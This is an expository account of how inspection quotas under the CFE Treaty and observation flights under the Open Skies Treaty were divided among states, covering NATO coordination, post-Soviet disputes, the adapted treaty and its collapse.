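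Sharing therefore makes the greatest difference when cheating is confined to a few places. At 10 per cent, a state with 16 inspections has a good chance of discovering a violation by itself. At 1 per cent, allies could get most of the benefit of sharing by promising to report any violation they found, without exchanging full inspection reports. But each would have to trust the others to keep that promise, since a government might stay quiet to protect its relations with the inspected state or because it considered the violation too small to matter.

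The comparison exaggerates how isolated the states would have been, because the Joint Consultative Group normally received a copy of each inspection report. But governments had no duty to share the conclusions they drew from those reports.

### NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee

In May 1990, before governments signed the CFE treaty, NATO members created a Verification Coordinating Committee to coordinate inspections. They had rejected the NATO verification staff that the United States proposed in December 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the committee had two representatives from each of the sixteen members and usually met monthly. It took every decision by consensus, so no government could lose inspections in a vote. A small professional staff led by Leo Verbruggen, a retired Dutch naval captain, prepared its work. The committee still exists, and NATO's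 *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)* (2022) lists avoiding unwanted duplication of national efforts among its purposes.

Several Western experts had wanted a much stronger agency. Koulik and Kokoski report that it could have collected and analysed data for the whole alliance, worked with intelligence services and dealt with the Warsaw Pact on complaints. Governments instead let the committee and its staff coordinate inspections and review the information, but not decide whether a state had violated the treaty.

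The committee's hardest task was dividing the inspections. The official US history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists explains that it started from each member's share of NATO's passive quota and applied that percentage to the inspections available in the east. As a formula, a member's starting share was

a = (p / P_NATO) × P_East

where p is the member's own passive quota, P_NATO the total for all NATO members and P_East the total for the eastern states. A country that had to accept a tenth of the inspections in NATO could thus make a tenth of NATO's inspections in the east. On the lists of February 1991, Germany would have received about 62 of the 251 inspections that NATO planned for the first 120 days, and Luxembourg less than one.

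The United States had 8 per cent of NATO's passive quota, so the formula gave it about 20 inspections. American officials argued that the number of objects of verification was a poor measure of what their country contributed to NATO. They also pointed to their experience with inspections and their ability to pay for them. European governments replied that the United States was one ally among sixteen and that they had a right to take part in the security of their own continent. After what the history calls heated debate, the committee gave the United States 45 inspections, or about 18 per cent of NATO's total.

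This was more than twice what the formula allowed, but much less than American planners had expected. They had assumed their teams would make 20 to 50 per cent of NATO's inspections, or 60 to 150 in all. The estimate fell partly because the Soviet Union had declared fewer objects than expected, and partly because most allies insisted on using their own rights. The US inspection agency had planned for 16 teams and eventually cut that to eight. Colonel Lawrence Kelley, its chief of operations in Europe, had misgivings about the cut because it left no reserve if anything went wrong.

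Members with few objects of verification wanted fewer inspections because they had only a handful of treaty experts and little interest in paying for full teams. They gave inspections to the United States on condition that their own inspectors could join the American teams. This saved them money and let their officers see eastern bases, but the United States remained responsible for the inspections.

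### Scheduling the visits

Even with a fair division of inspections, the allies had to decide which country each would visit, and when. Most NATO members wanted to inspect Russia, and the protocol limited how many teams a state had to host at once. Without a schedule, two allies could have sent teams to the same site on the same day, or the alliance could have sent a country more teams than it had to host.

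John Reppert, an American colonel, proposed a solution in December 1990. He drew up a grid with the eastern states and the Soviet military districts along one side and three-day blocks along the other. Each government signed up for a block in a particular country, and the committee's staff negotiated with governments whose requests conflicted. The 120 days contained 40 blocks, so NATO had to average more than six inspections per block to complete all 251.

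Governments chose the object of verification themselves. This suited members that did not want to reveal detailed inspection plans, since their allies needed to know only the country and the dates. But two allies could choose the same regiment several weeks apart, unless the second had seen the first one's report.

NATO let its members share such reports through a database called VERITY. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it held the members' annual data on their forces, information from their inspection reports and data on the destruction of weapons. VERITY had no legal status, but it made NATO more like the model's case of sixteen states sharing their results than its case of sixteen states working alone. In November 1993 NATO also offered the eastern states access.

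Cooperation was harder when it involved jointly owned equipment. NATO had its own fleet of AWACS radar aircraft, flown by crews from eleven countries, and a senior NATO official suggested fitting them with sensors to observe forces on the ground. Koulik and Kokoski report that the allies disagreed because some preferred to keep verification under national control.

### Who judged violations

Even when allies shared their findings, each government judged compliance for itself. Under the treaty, receiving another state's data did not mean accepting it as accurate. A government with doubts could raise them directly with the other state or take them to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna.

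The Joint Consultative Group had no inspectors of its own and played no part in allocating inspections. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group* (Federation of American Scientists), it held two regular sessions a year of up to four weeks each, and its members took turns chairing. Any state could also call an extra session, which had to open within 15 days. The proceedings were confidential unless the group decided otherwise.

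Any member could put any issue related to the treaty on the agenda, including a suspected violation. But the group took decisions by consensus, which the treaty defined as the absence of any objection, so a state accused of cheating could block a finding against itself. The group could still clear up misunderstandings and make a government explain itself in front of the other members.

Its first session dealt with a dispute that affected the number of inspections. NATO had expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600 objects of verification, but the Soviet list at signature contained only 895. The Soviet Union had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of its declared objects in the first 120 days, so the shorter list reduced the number from 320 to 179. According to the Soviet explanations summarised by Koulik and Kokoski, the army had merged some understrength units, turned others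 into storage sites and withdrawn forces from Eastern Europe. It also appeared to have removed all treaty-limited equipment from its chemical, communications and control units, which eliminated 360 objects. The revised Soviet list of February 1991 added only 15 objects.

Allies could strengthen their position in the Joint Consultative Group by inspecting together. In the first 120 days, guests from allied countries joined 22 of the 44 US inspections. The Federation of American Scientists credits multinational teams with giving NATO a united front in the group, including in the dispute with Russia over the definition of a declared site. A host could less easily dismiss a complaint as one government's opinion if officers from several countries had seen the same thing.

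When discussion failed, governments had to rely on political pressure. As a last resort, a state could withdraw by giving 150 days' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests. Before the treaty entered into force, governments could also hold up ratification. After signing, the Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not limit three motorised rifle divisions it had transferred to coastal defence. NATO governments disagreed, and the dispute delayed ratification until the two sides settled it after seven months of negotiations.

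## The CFE Treaty after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, 1991 to 2023

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, seven months before governments began to carry out the CFE Treaty. The treaty still divided its members into two groups. NATO was a working alliance, while the eastern group had no common headquarters and several of its members feared Russia, the largest member. The inspections nevertheless ran for fifteen years with few disputes. They broke down in 2007, when Russia and NATO were quarrelling over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova and over NATO's expansion. The division into two groups had made that quarrel harder to settle.

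### Dividing the Soviet share

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not want to join the treaty because they regarded the Soviet troops on their soil as an occupying army and feared that joining would make their presence look legitimate. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in October 1991 the other governments agreed to leave the three countries out but kept counting Soviet weapons there against the Soviet limits.

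Besides Russia, eight new states had forces on their territory that came under the treaty. In January 1992 Russia's representative argued that only Russia needed to ratify, and its negotiator, Valery Shustov, declared that Russia would coordinate inspections, escorts and weapons cuts for all of them. Ukraine and the others refused, and each became a separate member with its own duties and right to inspect. Their refusal also left the eastern group with no equivalent of the NATO committee that coordinated inspections for the west.

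The eight successor states still had to divide the Soviet Union's allowance of weapons. Russia asked for two-thirds of the ground weapons but got 52 per cent under the agreement the states signed in Tashkent on 15 May 1992.

| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | 11,480 | 6,415 | 3,450 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 5,050 | 4,040 | 1,090 | 330 |
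| Belarus | 1,800 | 2,600 | 1,615 | 260 | 80 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia (each) | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 5,150 | 1,500 |

Armenia and Azerbaijan, then at war over Nagorno-Karabakh, both demanded more tanks than the experts proposed, but received identical allowances. Kazakhstan received no allowance, but part of its territory lay in the treaty's zone, so like Iceland it still had to accept at least one challenge inspection a year.

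The new members signed in Oslo on 5 June 1992, which brought the total to 29, and the division of Czechoslovakia in 1993 made it 30. The eastern group had grown from six states to fourteen. The number of inspections that the east had to accept stayed about the same, but the growth of the group weakened the rule that a state could inspect another member of its own group at most five times a year. Under that rule, the Soviet Union's five partners could have made at most 25 inspections of it a year, while Russia's thirteen could make up to 65, which would have left far fewer for NATO. There is no sign that the eastern states tried this, and several of them never inspected anyone.

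### Who inspected whom

*The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) cites a German government report's total of 2,351 inspections between July 1992 and November 1995. NATO members carried out 1,557 of them, about two-thirds, and the fourteen eastern states carried out the other 794. On average, an eastern state had to accept more than twice as many inspections as it carried out. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none.

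Wallner attributes the gap to a lack of coordination in the east. A country that inspects alone pays more, finds the work harder and learns less than one that plans with allies. The treaty gave all these states an equal right to inspect, but a new government facing a war or an economic collapse could make little use of it.

Nobody knows how often the eastern states inspected one another. NATO's database recorded only western inspections until June 1994, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that no other body kept a full list. Wallner counts 20 inspections between eastern states that western officers joined as guests by November 1995, so the total by then was at least 20.

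NATO had a reason to want eastern states to inspect each other rarely, since every inspection of Russia by Ukraine or Poland used up one that a NATO member might have made. But it had no authority to limit these inspections. In January 1993 its members instead invited the heads of the eastern verification agencies to NATO headquarters and proposed that eastern officers join NATO teams, each commanded by one NATO country. The agencies accepted. The Federation of American Scientists traces the offer to political pressure after the revolutions of 1989 to 1991, and says Belgium, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands were most in favour. It does not mention any wish to save quota.

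Taking eastern officers as guests on NATO teams probably did save some inspections. For example, a Polish officer on a German team saw the same Russian regiment he would have seen on a Polish inspection, so the two countries together used one inspection instead of two. By November 1995, 165 eastern guests had taken part in NATO inspections, and officers from allied countries had joined 1,247 of the 1,557 inspections. General Heinz Loquai, who ran the German verification centre, recalled that host countries in the east at first found it hard to understand why the guests were there. It took longer to arrange for western guests to join eastern teams. Some eastern states invited them late in 1993, but NATO's committee agreed only in June 1994, after considerable discussion.

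The eastern states began to use VERITY, NATO's inspection database, in March 1994. The Federation of American Scientists lists Armenia and Azerbaijan as the exceptions, while Wallner lists only Moldova. In both accounts, Georgia and Kazakhstan, which made no inspections, could now read the reports of states that did.

### The record in numbers

The On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out American inspections, kept a yearly count of its work, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces it.

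| Period | Declared sites | Challenge inspections | Inspections of weapons reductions | US inspectors on other countries' teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 1992 | 43 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Year to November 1993 | 16 | 2 | 49 | 86 |
| Year to November 1994 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 89 |
| Year to November 1995 | 14 | 1 | 41 | 50 |
| November 1995 to March 1996 | 31 | 7 | none | 56 |

Visits to declared sites rose and fell with the treaty's percentages, so they were frequent in the two 120-day periods and rare in the three years between, when American teams mostly watched other countries destroy weapons. Only 16 of the 132 American inspections that counted against a quota were challenge inspections. In 1991, when the West still feared a hidden Soviet army, Koulik and Kokoski had expected challenge inspections to be the most important kind.

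For the treaty as a whole, the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* reports more than 2,500 inspections by November 1995, somewhat above Wallner's figure, with disputes in fewer than 50 of them. Zellner and Dunay's *When the Past Meets the Future* (1998) puts the total at about 3,000 two years later, and Simonet's *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (2025) counts more than 5,500 over twenty years. The pace therefore fell from about 600 a year in the first five years to fewer than 200 a year in the next fifteen. In that later period, most of the weapons cuts that inspection teams had gone to watch were over, and Russia stopped taking part in December 2007.

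Totals for weapons vary in the same way. Wallner reports that the members had destroyed, converted or otherwise removed 47,424 weapons by November 1995, or 95 per cent of what the treaty required. The Federation of American Scientists gives 50,170 for the same date and says this exceeded the requirement. Six months later the member governments announced a total of more than 58,000, and Simonet gives more than 72,000 for the whole life of the treaty.

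The treaty did not cause all of these cuts. The United States had moved tanks from Germany to the Gulf War and then sent many of its troops home, and Russia could no longer pay for the Soviet army. In November 1995 the western group held 57,194 weapons, a quarter below its ceilings. The eastern group's holdings had fallen from 110,581 to 73,619, about 7 per cent below its ceilings.

### Violations

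Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Russia and Ukraine missed their targets for November 1995. Belarus had stopped cutting up tanks in February because of the cost and said it would rather sell them. It resumed in October, after Germany promised help and the first technical assistance arrived. Russia had promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons that the Soviet Union had moved beyond the Urals before signing, and had dealt with about a third. The other members later agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave vehicles in the open with their hoods up until they rotted.

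Fighting kept inspectors out of parts of the Caucasus where they might have found violations, so nobody could verify how many weapons Armenia and Azerbaijan had captured or lost.

The most serious breach was in the "flank zone", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, where the treaty limited Russia's weapons. The zone covered more than half of European Russia, but Russia could station only a sixth as many tanks there as in the small Kaliningrad region. After war broke out in Chechnya, in the southern part of the zone, Russia exceeded the limits. It also left several categories of weapons out of its declarations, including those of its marines, those of a paratroop regiment with peacekeeping duties, and several hundred that it described as awaiting removal. Wallner estimates that the Russian figures were distorted by almost 50 per cent.

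Inspectors could count the tanks at a Russian base, but the dispute was about which tanks counted towards the limit, so more inspections would not have resolved it. Governments negotiated a settlement in May 1996. They shrank the zone and let Russia keep 8,716 weapons in the old area until 1999, about twice the original limit of 4,360. In exchange for accepting more Russian weapons near their borders, the neighbours got more information about them. Russia agreed to report on the remaining zone every six months and to accept ten additional inspections a year in the districts removed from the zone. Ukraine accepted one more in Odessa.

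### NATO members in the eastern group

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004, after which 22 of the treaty's 30 members belonged to NATO. All six stayed in the eastern group under the original treaty, which balanced that group's forces against NATO's. A diplomat quoted by both Dunay and Zellner called the idea of such a treaty "political science fiction".

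The quotas remained formally workable, but the rules about groups now had odd effects. Based on the lists of February 1991, Poland would have had to accept 20 inspections a year in the long run. Russia could use only five of them because it was also in the eastern group, whereas it could have used ten if it had been in the other group. A limit meant to protect NATO's access to the east now restricted Russia's inspections of a NATO member. Poland could likewise inspect Russia only five times a year, while Norway had no such limit.

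The ceilings on weapons caused more trouble. Polish tanks still counted towards the eastern total after Poland joined NATO, so every country that changed sides increased the number of weapons NATO could have without breaking the treaty. The Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, had no limits because the original treaty had no provision for new countries to join it.

According to Zellner and Dunay, Russia proposed to redefine a group as states with a joint military command, which only NATO had, and to cap the alliance as a whole. Existing allies would have had to give up part of their allowance each time a country joined, which would have made further enlargement much harder. NATO proposed in February 1997 to abolish the groups and set a limit for each country, and its approach prevailed.

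### The adapted treaty of 1999

Thirty governments signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. The OSCE, or Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, is the successor to the CSCE. The agreement replaced the group limits with two limits for each state:

- A national ceiling covered all five kinds of weapon that a state owned in the treaty area, wherever it kept them.
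- A territorial ceiling covered the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, including those of its allies.

A state could normally raise a ceiling only if another state lowered its own by at least as much. In any five-year period it could add 40 tanks or 20 per cent of its national tank ceiling, whichever was more, up to 150 tanks. A larger increase needed the consent of every member. Foreign forces could be stationed in a country only with its explicit agreement, which mattered to Georgia and Moldova. Other European members of the OSCE could apply to join.

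The governments began the talks on the understanding that the verification rules would stay the same, but the finished text changed them substantially.

| Rule | Original treaty, long-run period | Adapted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive quota | 15% of objects a year | 20% of objects a year |
| Rounding | Not specified | To the nearest whole number |
| Challenge inspections | Up to 23% of declared-site inspections | Up to 23%, rounded |
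| Most from one country | 50% of the passive quota | 50% of the passive quota |
| Inspections within a group | Five a year per pair | No groups, so no limit of this kind |
| Who decides active quotas | Each group | Each state, by notifying the others |
| Additional inspections | Russia 10 and Ukraine 1, from the 1996 agreement | Russia 10 and Ukraine 1 |

When the quota rose from 15 to 20 per cent of a state's objects, the inspected state paid for three-quarters of its quota and the inspecting states paid for the rest. A state with 100 objects therefore had to accept 20 inspections a year instead of 15, but still paid for only 15. The inspecting states also had to pay for the additional visits to Russia and Ukraine.

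The agreement also created inspections of much larger areas, up to 10,000 square kilometres, where a state had notified the others of certain military activity. These inspections did not count toward the quota, and the host state paid for them.

The new text covered active quotas in less detail than the old. Each state had to announce by 15 January how many inspections it was entitled to make that year, but the section on quotas had no formula for working out the number. The groups had been the only bodies responsible for sharing out inspections, and the section gave no committee that task once they were removed. If twenty governments all wanted to inspect Russia, the only limits were Russia's passive quota, the 50 per cent rule and a maximum of two teams in the country at once. NATO members could have gone on dividing the visits among themselves, and the text allowed states to coordinate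 "as they deem appropriate", but a country outside NATO might have found the quota used up before its team was ready.

### Why it never entered into force

All thirty signatories had to ratify the adapted treaty before it could enter into force. Three years after the signing, only Belarus and Ukraine had ratified it, according to Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*. Russia and Kazakhstan ratified it later, and SIPRI's *Conventional arms control* lists no other ratifications.

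NATO members at first delayed ratifying the adapted treaty because Russia still had too many weapons in the North Caucasus. They also insisted that Russia withdraw its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at Istanbul. Russia maintained that the troops had nothing to do with the treaty's entry into force. Simonet, a former adviser to the French delegation at the OSCE, attributes the deadlock to the Bush administration's decision to make withdrawal a condition. Lachowski (2009), in *The CFE Treaty One Year After Its Suspension*, blames Russia for ignoring its political commitments, the United States for subordinating the treaty to its wider dealings with Russia, and the European allies for going along with Washington.

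Everyone therefore went on applying a treaty that all thirty governments had agreed was out of date.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on 12 December 2007, complaining of the American presence in eastern Europe and NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted text. For almost four years the NATO members kept meeting their obligations to Russia, hoping it would return. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced it would stop meeting certain obligations to Russia, and its allies did the same. They kept the treaty in force among themselves and with the remaining eastern members.

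Russia continued to attend the Joint Consultative Group until 11 March 2015, when it left. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* reports that Russia asked Belarus to represent it. Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan stayed in the treaty. Inspections continued, but unevenly. The Arms Control Association's *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty* summarises reports to the OSCE in which Romania described its teams as active and Bulgaria said it had neither made nor received any CFE inspections.

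In May 2023, fifteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian parliament voted to leave the treaty altogether. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said it had "long ceased to correspond to reality" (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, 2023). On 7 November, the day the withdrawal took effect, NATO members announced their own suspensions. Canada's notice took effect three months later (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag inzake conventionele strijdkrachten in Europa*, published by the Dutch government as the treaty's depositary). Belarus suspended in 2024 and Kazakhstan in 2025, according to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

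Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg called their suspension of the treaty reversible. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* describes this reversibility as largely theoretical, because resumption depends on Russia's return or an end to the war. Under the law of treaties, states that suspend a treaty must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption, though it is unclear which acts this would rule out in practice.

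### Design faults and political causes

Russia's stated reasons for leaving the treaty concerned alliances, bases and ratification, not the number of inspections it had to accept. The quota system had already survived the break-up of the treaty's largest member, the Soviet Union, and inspectors and escorts had disagreed on fewer than one visit in fifty. A different way of counting inspections seems unlikely to have persuaded Russia to withdraw its troops from Moldova or NATO to stop admitting members.

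The treaty's design did contribute to its failure in one respect, because it tied inspections to the ceilings on weapons. Each state had its own passive quota, which it could have kept whatever happened to the alliances, but the ceilings applied to groups of states. Once countries began to change sides, governments had to renegotiate the ceilings, and they put the improved inspection rules in the same agreement. Any one of thirty governments could delay that agreement, and NATO members used this power to press Russia on its troops abroad. If ceilings and inspections had been in separate agreements, the one on inspections might have survived the failure of the one on ceilings.

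The quotas had faults that would have remained even if relations had stayed friendly. Poor states could not afford to use their inspection rights, and under the adapted treaty they would have had to pay for some of the inspections they made. Inspections also stopped where fighting started. Dunay argues that the treaty could work only in peacetime, since governments at war do not give up weapons that might help them win.

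### Using CFE methods in Ukraine

Simonet proposed in March 2025 that a ceasefire in Ukraine should include a "mini-CFE". Russia and Ukraine would withdraw heavy weapons from agreed areas, limit how many they held, exchange data on their forces and allow inspections. He cites as a precedent the Balkan arms control agreement that followed the 1995 Dayton peace accords, which used the CFE's five categories of weapon and led to the destruction of 6,580 weapons. He suggests the OSCE could monitor the arrangement. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* argues for a new agreement on conventional weapons across the continent after the war.

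Simonet does not propose a number of inspections or how to divide them. Two countries could simply inspect each other, so agreeing on these looks easier than finding inspectors whom both would admit. Graef (2025) points out that EU and NATO members have adopted a policy that excludes military inspections in Russia and Belarus, and he doubts that the OSCE currently has the capacity for a large role in arms control.

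Simonet would also add drones to the list of limited weapons, because they have been used so heavily in the fighting. The CFE rule that let hosts keep inspectors out of buildings with only narrow doors would be hard to apply to them, since many of the drones used in Ukraine are small enough for a soldier to carry through an ordinary door. Inspectors would need access to far more buildings, or the two sides would have to count something larger, such as launch vehicles or drone factories.

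## The Open Skies Treaty: how observation flights were allotted

The Open Skies Treaty does not limit weapons, so its negotiators did not have to protect a balance between two alliances and did not need fixed groups like those in CFE. Article III contains the rules on quotas and Annex A lists the numbers in the official text published by the Government of Canada.

### How many flights each state had to accept

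Each state's passive quota is a fixed number of flights a year, which the negotiators wrote into Annex A in 1992.

| Passive quota (flights a year) | Members |
|---|---|
| 42 | United States; Russia and Belarus together |
| 12 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| 7 | Norway |
| 6 | Benelux (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together), Denmark, Poland, Romania |
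| 4 | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain |
| 2 | Portugal |

These quotas add up to 225 flights a year. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993), they roughly follow the size of each country. The match is loose, since Canada is slightly larger than the United States but has 12 flights to the United States' 42, and Spain is larger than Germany but has a third of Germany's quota. Military importance and bargaining probably also influenced the quotas.

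A fixed number of flights is a less precise quota than CFE's percentage of military units, but it is harder to manipulate, because a government cannot lower its Open Skies quota by merging regiments or moving tanks out of them.

What a flight can photograph depends on how far the aircraft may fly. Annex A sets a maximum distance for each airfield where a flight can begin: 945 kilometres from the Benelux airfield near Brussels, 1,200 from either of the two in Germany, and 5,000 to 6,500 from the four in Russia. These distances were meant to let flights cover all of each member's territory, according to American officials' article-by-article analysis, published by the Federation of American Scientists. *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023) reports that one flight typically covers 30 to 50 military sites in fair weather. At that rate, 42 flights a year over Russia and Belarus could photograph 1,260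 to 2,100 sites, counting repeats, but the photographs would not show what is inside buildings.

Hosts have fewer grounds for refusing a flight than they had for refusing a CFE challenge inspection. They cannot close any area for reasons of national security, and can prohibit a flight only if it breaks the treaty's rules. A host that prohibits a flight must send all the other members a written explanation within seven days, and the flight counts against neither side's quota. A flight cut short by bad weather does count. If the host supplied the aircraft and its engines or cameras failed, the observing state can choose whether to count the flight, but it may keep the images only if it counts it.

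The quotas also affected when the treaty could take effect, because it needed 20 ratifications, including those of every state with a passive quota of eight or more. Russia, Belarus, the United States and the seven states with quotas of 12 could therefore each delay it alone.

### The right to fly

A state's active quota consists of separate numbers for each country it may fly over. Germany might have three flights over Russia and Belarus and one over Ukraine, for a total active quota of four. Article III limits these numbers in several ways:

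- **Passive quota of the observed state.** All the flights over a country together cannot exceed its passive quota.
- **Own passive quota.** A state cannot make more flights in total than it must accept, so Portugal can make at most two a year.
- **Reciprocity.** Any state may make as many flights over another as the other may make over it.
- **The 50 per cent cap.** No state may make more flights over another than half of its own total active quota or half of the other's passive quota, whichever is less, rounded up.

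The Open Skies Treaty ties a state's right to observe to its duty to accept observation, so a state cannot demand a large share of the flights while staying mostly closed itself. CFE had no such link for individual states.

American officials say the negotiators intended the 50 per cent cap to stop a few states from monopolising the flights. Spain has a passive quota of four, so no country can make more than two flights over it a year. The cap has rarely limited Russia and Belarus. *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020) found that Portugal, Spain and Greece were the only European states over which they had used all the flights the cap allowed.

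The part of the cap that depends on a state's own active quota is harder to apply. Article III defines the total active quota as the sum of a state's flights over all the others. Annex A's first distribution gave Germany four flights, three of them over Russia and Belarus. Read literally, the cap would have allowed only two of those three, half of Germany's total. It would also have forbidden three of the eight American flights over Russia and Belarus. The American officials' example avoids this problem. In it, the cap lets Germany make six flights over Russia, which is half of 12, the largest active quota Germany could hold.

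A state can transfer some or all of its flights over a country to another state, but only if the country being overflown agrees. For example, France could transfer one of its flights over Russia to Germany with the consent of Russia and Belarus. The receiving state may make more flights than its own passive quota or reciprocity would allow, but the 50 per cent cap still applies.

Some flights fall outside the quotas. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe could ask for extraordinary flights over a country during a crisis, with that country's consent, and any two members can agree to extra flights over each other. The Senate committee thought extraordinary flights could reassure a government, without making it wait for the next yearly distribution, that its neighbour was not massing troops for an attack.

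### Dividing the flights each year

Passive quotas stay the same from year to year, but the members review active quotas annually in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, following the procedure in Annex L of the treaty. By 1 October, any state that wants a different set of flights for the following year tells the others which countries it wants to fly over. If the requests for a country fit within its passive quota, every state gets what it asked for; if not, the interested states must agree among themselves. In both cases the Commission must approve the result by consensus.

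If the members cannot agree within three weeks on how to divide the flights over a country, the previous year's distribution for that country continues. Suppose Norway has two flights over Russia and Belarus and asks for three, but the members' requests total 45, three more than the quota. If nobody gives way, Norway keeps its two flights and every other state keeps its previous number.

Under this fallback, a deadlock over one country should leave every state with the flights it already had. But the rule favours states that are happy with their share, since they lose nothing by refusing to compromise, and it doesn't help new members, which have no earlier share to keep. It also protects flights less than its wording suggests. A dispute between Russia and Georgia in 2017 stopped all flights for 2018.

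Members must also avoid arriving at the same time. By 1 November they can announce how many flights they plan over each country in each quarter of the next year. The announced flights over one country cannot exceed 16 in a quarter. This limit allows 64 flights a year, so it does not reduce even the largest quotas, but it prevents observers from making all 42 flights over Russia and Belarus within six months. A host normally need not accept more than one flight at a time. If two states want the same dates and cannot agree, they draw lots.

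In practice, governments do most of this work at one meeting. The OSCE's *Quota distribution* (2010), a paper by the German delegation, describes a two-day conference, held in Vienna since 2006, at which officials from the capitals and the verification agencies negotiate the next year's flights. Co-ordinators handle the requests for the countries assigned to them, and the conference makes a preliminary schedule. The Commission adopts the distribution in October. The German delegation reported that members had seldom needed to amend it during the year.

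### Two kinds of group

Members that form a group can either pool their active quotas and keep separate passive ones, or ask for one active and one passive quota for the whole group.

The Western European Union, a defence organisation whose members included France, Germany and Britain, chose to pool only active quotas. The American officials write that it announced such a group when governments signed the treaty, but a year later the Senate committee mentioned only that its members had discussed the idea. Members of such a group can redistribute their flights for the current year without the consent of the country they fly over, which other countries would need. If France gave Germany its three flights over Russia and Belarus, Germany could make six. Russia and Belarus would have a right to prompt notice but could not object.

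Russia and Belarus chose a single quota. Other states can make up to 42 flights a year over the two countries together, and may use all of them over Russia. Either country can carry out the group's own flights, but each flight counts against the common active quota.

The difference also affects flights that cross a border inside a group. If a Russian aircraft observed France and then Germany on one mission, it would use two of Russia's flights, one from France's passive quota and one from Germany's. It could photograph up to 1,400 kilometres of its route over France, starting from Orléans, and another 1,200 over Germany, with its cameras off in between. A Canadian aircraft that flew from Russia into Belarus would use only one flight, but the distance limit for its starting airfield would apply to the whole route.

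The Benelux countries share one quota of six flights, much as Russia and Belarus share theirs, but they are not legally a group. Article XIV instead treats Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as a single state for the rules on flights. They remain three separate members of the Consultative Commission, and each can block a decision. They can end the arrangement by notifying the other members at least 60 days before the end of a year.

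Pooling active quotas could put a state outside the group at a disadvantage. In the first distribution, Germany and the Russia-Belarus group each had three flights over the other. If Germany took over France's flights, making six in total, Russia and Belarus would still have only three over Germany. Article III therefore lets an outside state concentrate its flights as well. It may make 50 per cent more flights over any member of the group than its active quota for that member, rounded up, or two flights if it has no active quota for that member.

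Russia and Belarus could thus raise their flights over Germany from three to five, since half as many again is 4.5, rounded up. They could also make two flights over Spain, where they had none. But they would have to give up the same number over other members of the group, so their total over the Western European Union would remain 13. American officials explain that the negotiators wanted to compensate outside states without penalising countries for forming a group. The compensation was incomplete in this example, because Germany could make up to six flights and Russia and Belarus only five.

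An outside state can also complain to the Consultative Commission that a group is unduly restricting its right to reciprocity. This provision adds little, because any member can already raise any issue there. The American officials say the drafters included it to satisfy states that were worried about groups. The notice period is probably more useful. States must give six months' notice to form a group after signing the treaty, admit a new member, leave or switch to the other kind of group. Changes to a group with a single quota take effect only on 1 January after the next annual review, so other states can plan their requests around them.

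### The first distribution

The negotiators wrote the first division of flights into Annex A rather than leaving it to the Commission. It applied among the states that had ratified, from the treaty's entry into force in January 2002 until the end of 2003. Until the end of 2005, no state had to accept more than 75 per cent of its passive quota, rounded down. Russia and Belarus, whose passive quota was 42, therefore had to accept at most 31 flights.

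| Observed state | Passive quota | 75 per cent limit | Flights in the first distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Germany, Turkey (each) | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Poland | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 |
| Romania | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| France, Italy, United Kingdom (each) | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary (each) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
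| Canada | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Norway | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Benelux, Denmark (each) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Iceland, Spain (each) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Portugal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 225 | 165 | 89 |

Five states each received a flight over Poland, which breaks the rule because Poland's limit was four. The Senate committee's table totals 88 because it lists one Ukrainian flight over Turkey, but the treaty lists two.

The United States received 8 of the 28 flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia and Belarus could have claimed 8 flights over the United States in return, but they asked for and received only 4. American officials point out that reciprocity is a right and not an obligation.

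The other rules did not force Russia and Belarus to make this choice. They had 26 flights in total, so another four would have brought them to 30, within their passive quota of 42. The United States could have accepted 27 more flights before reaching its own limit. Russia and Belarus seem to have been more interested in Europe, since they chose to make 20 of their 26 flights over European NATO members, including Turkey.

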